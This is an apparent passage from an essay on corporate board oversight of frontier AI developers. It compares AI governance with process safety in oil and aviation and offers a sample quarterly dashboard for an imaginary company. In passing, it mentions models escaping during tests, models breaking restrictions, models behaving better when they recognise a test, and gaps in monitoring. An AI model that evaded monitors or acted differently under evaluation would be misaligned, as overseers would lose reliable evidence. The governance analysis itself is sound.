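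But courts have mostly applied the duty to companies that broke the law. When a Delaware judge dismissed the SolarWinds case, he doubted whether the duty applied in the same way to business risks such as hacking. Until recently, few laws governed how a company trained or released a model, which gave directors a similar defence. SB 53 weakens that defence, because a board that never asks whether the company is following its published framework is now neglecting a legal obligation.

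The duty also depends on where a company is incorporated. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Texas as its state of incorporation. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the stock, for bringing derivative suits. Few investors could meet a 3% threshold at a company the size of SpaceX.

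Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who delay a profitable model for the public's sake. It also makes it harder to show that directors have neglected the public, because they decide how to balance the public's interests against shareholders' and how to measure the benefit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought this left the company wide leeway. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

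Shareholders who want to enforce the Trust's own rules face a higher barrier. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's report mentions, those shares could be worth more than $100 billion. The founders, the trustees and the company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the most likely to be in dispute.

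### The case for copying industry

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a team inside the company that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. The team would tell directors how well the company controls its risks, and employees could bring concerns to it. Schuett thinks developers should adopt established practices from older industries before inventing new ones, even if those practices turn out to be insufficient.

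The first reason for borrowing the model is that the worst harms from AI, like refinery explosions, are rare and severe. A manager can release ten models without a disaster and conclude that the process works, much as BP took comfort from its falling injury rates. Someone has to keep asking about a disaster that has not happened. But nobody has shown that safety experts on boards prevent disasters. The argument shows that directors should watch these risks closely, but not that adding a director is the best way to ensure they do.

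Commercial pressure is the other reason. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which it must pay whether or not a model is ready. The founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders but not from those bills. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. If a delay cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $1.7 billion. A board that has seen the figure beforehand and kept enough cash to cover it can consider a warning on its merits. Sharma also wants companies to specify who can impose a pause and who can override it, and to record the reasons before the release.

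Competition weakens the comparison with industry, however. BP could repair a relief valve without worrying that a less careful company would then cause an explosion at the same refinery. An AI developer that waits may see a rival release an equally dangerous model, so the delay would cost money and prevent little harm. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. One company's directors can't solve this problem, but they can insist that managers prove a rival's model is comparable. They can also look for safeguards that are worth having whatever rivals do, such as preventing a model from escaping during tests.

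### Four objections

*There are no settled indicators.* A refinery can count its overdue inspections and compare its Tier 1 events with another company's. AI developers have no agreed definition of a serious incident, and Schuett lists the difficulty of assessing risk among the field's main problems. But the oil industry had no standard for process safety indicators either until after Texas City. Until AI developers agree on one, a board can at least track its company's figures from quarter to quarter.

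A harder version of this objection is that language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, whereas a corroded pipe does not change when it is inspected. Standardising the tests would not fix this. A board therefore needs evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests, and should trust a good test result less than a good pressure reading.

*Directors can ask useful questions even if the technology changes too quickly for them to keep up.* Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.2 at the end of April 2026 to version 3.4 by 8 July. In November the company added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A director who left research five years ago may be badly out of date. But directors don't need to be at the frontier of a science to ask about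 missing figures and recurring faults, as those at BP and Boeing should have done, and these questions will still be useful after several more generations of models.

The shortage of independent experts is more serious. Most people who understand advanced models have worked for a developer, advised one or started a company that sells to developers. OpenAI accepted such ties when it appointed Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's Trust has mostly chosen people with few ties to the industry and less knowledge of its hazards. Frazier called reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. A committee could include both kinds of member and pay for its own technical staff, so that nobody has to be both an expert and a complete outsider. BP's committee eventually had a similar mix.

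*Boards meet every quarter, but developers make decisions in days.* In the summer of 2026, a disregarded alert involving OpenAI's models became a public scandal in under four weeks. Directors meeting in mid-June and mid-September would have missed all of it. Drilling has the same problem, since the crew on the Deepwater Horizon had one evening to act. The usual answer in industry is to give someone on the spot the power to stop work, decide in advance who that is, and make sure nobody suffers for using it. A board can approve those rules in a quarterly meeting. It can also require managers to call the committee's chair within a day of certain events. Schuett concedes that audits slow a company down and that managers can capture the auditors. A committee can also be captured and slow the company down, although a slower release is sometimes the purpose.

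### What directors could read each quarter

The figures below are for an imaginary developer. Each item appears beside the process safety measure it most resembles.

| Item in the board's papers | Last quarter | This quarter | Nearest process safety indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that harmed people or systems outside the company | 0 | 0 | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, though AI has no agreed thresholds |
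| Recorded cases of a model breaking its restrictions in tests | 9 | 14 | Tier 3 near misses |
| Share of AI agents' work inside the company that monitors covered | 50% | 82% | Share of gas detectors and alarms in working order |
| Severe alerts that staff did not resolve within 30 minutes | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | Alarms that operators answered late |
| Safety fixes past their deadline | 3 of 38 | 6 of 40 | Overdue repairs and inspections |
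| Faults that returned after managers reported them fixed | 1 | 3 | Repeated audit findings |
| Required tests that managers waived, with names and reasons | 0 | 1 | Safety devices that staff bypassed |
| Employees' safety concerns still open after 30 days | 5 | 4 | Unresolved hazard reports |
| Best score on cyberattack tests, as a share of the company's limit | 45% | 70% | None |
| Tests in which the model appeared to know it was being tested | 6% | 11% | None |
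| Comparable models that rivals have released | 1 | 2 | None |

A director who read only the first line would be as comfortable as John Dow was at Pike River. The 56% rise in recorded breaches on the second line looks alarming, but monitors also covered much more of the agents' work. If breaches were equally common in the unmonitored work, the true totals were about 18 last quarter (9 ÷ 0.50) and 17 this quarter (14 ÷ 0.82), so the company may have become slightly safer. The director should then ask what the unmonitored 18% of the work consisted of, because it can easily be the most dangerous part. OpenAI, for example, had not switched on its monitor for the cyberattack tests that went wrong.

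The rise in overdue fixes, from 8% to 15% of the total, is a clearer warning. Three faults also came back after managers had declared them fixed. A director doesn't need to understand machine learning to ask who closed those cases and what evidence they had.

The cyberattack score has no industrial equivalent because a refinery doesn't acquire a new hazard unless somebody changes the plant or what goes into it. A developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. The score rose by 25 points in a quarter and is 30 points below the limit. At that rate it would reach the limit in about 16 weeks, shortly after the next quarterly meeting. It could easily rise faster, so the directors should agree at this meeting which safeguards the company must have in place by then.
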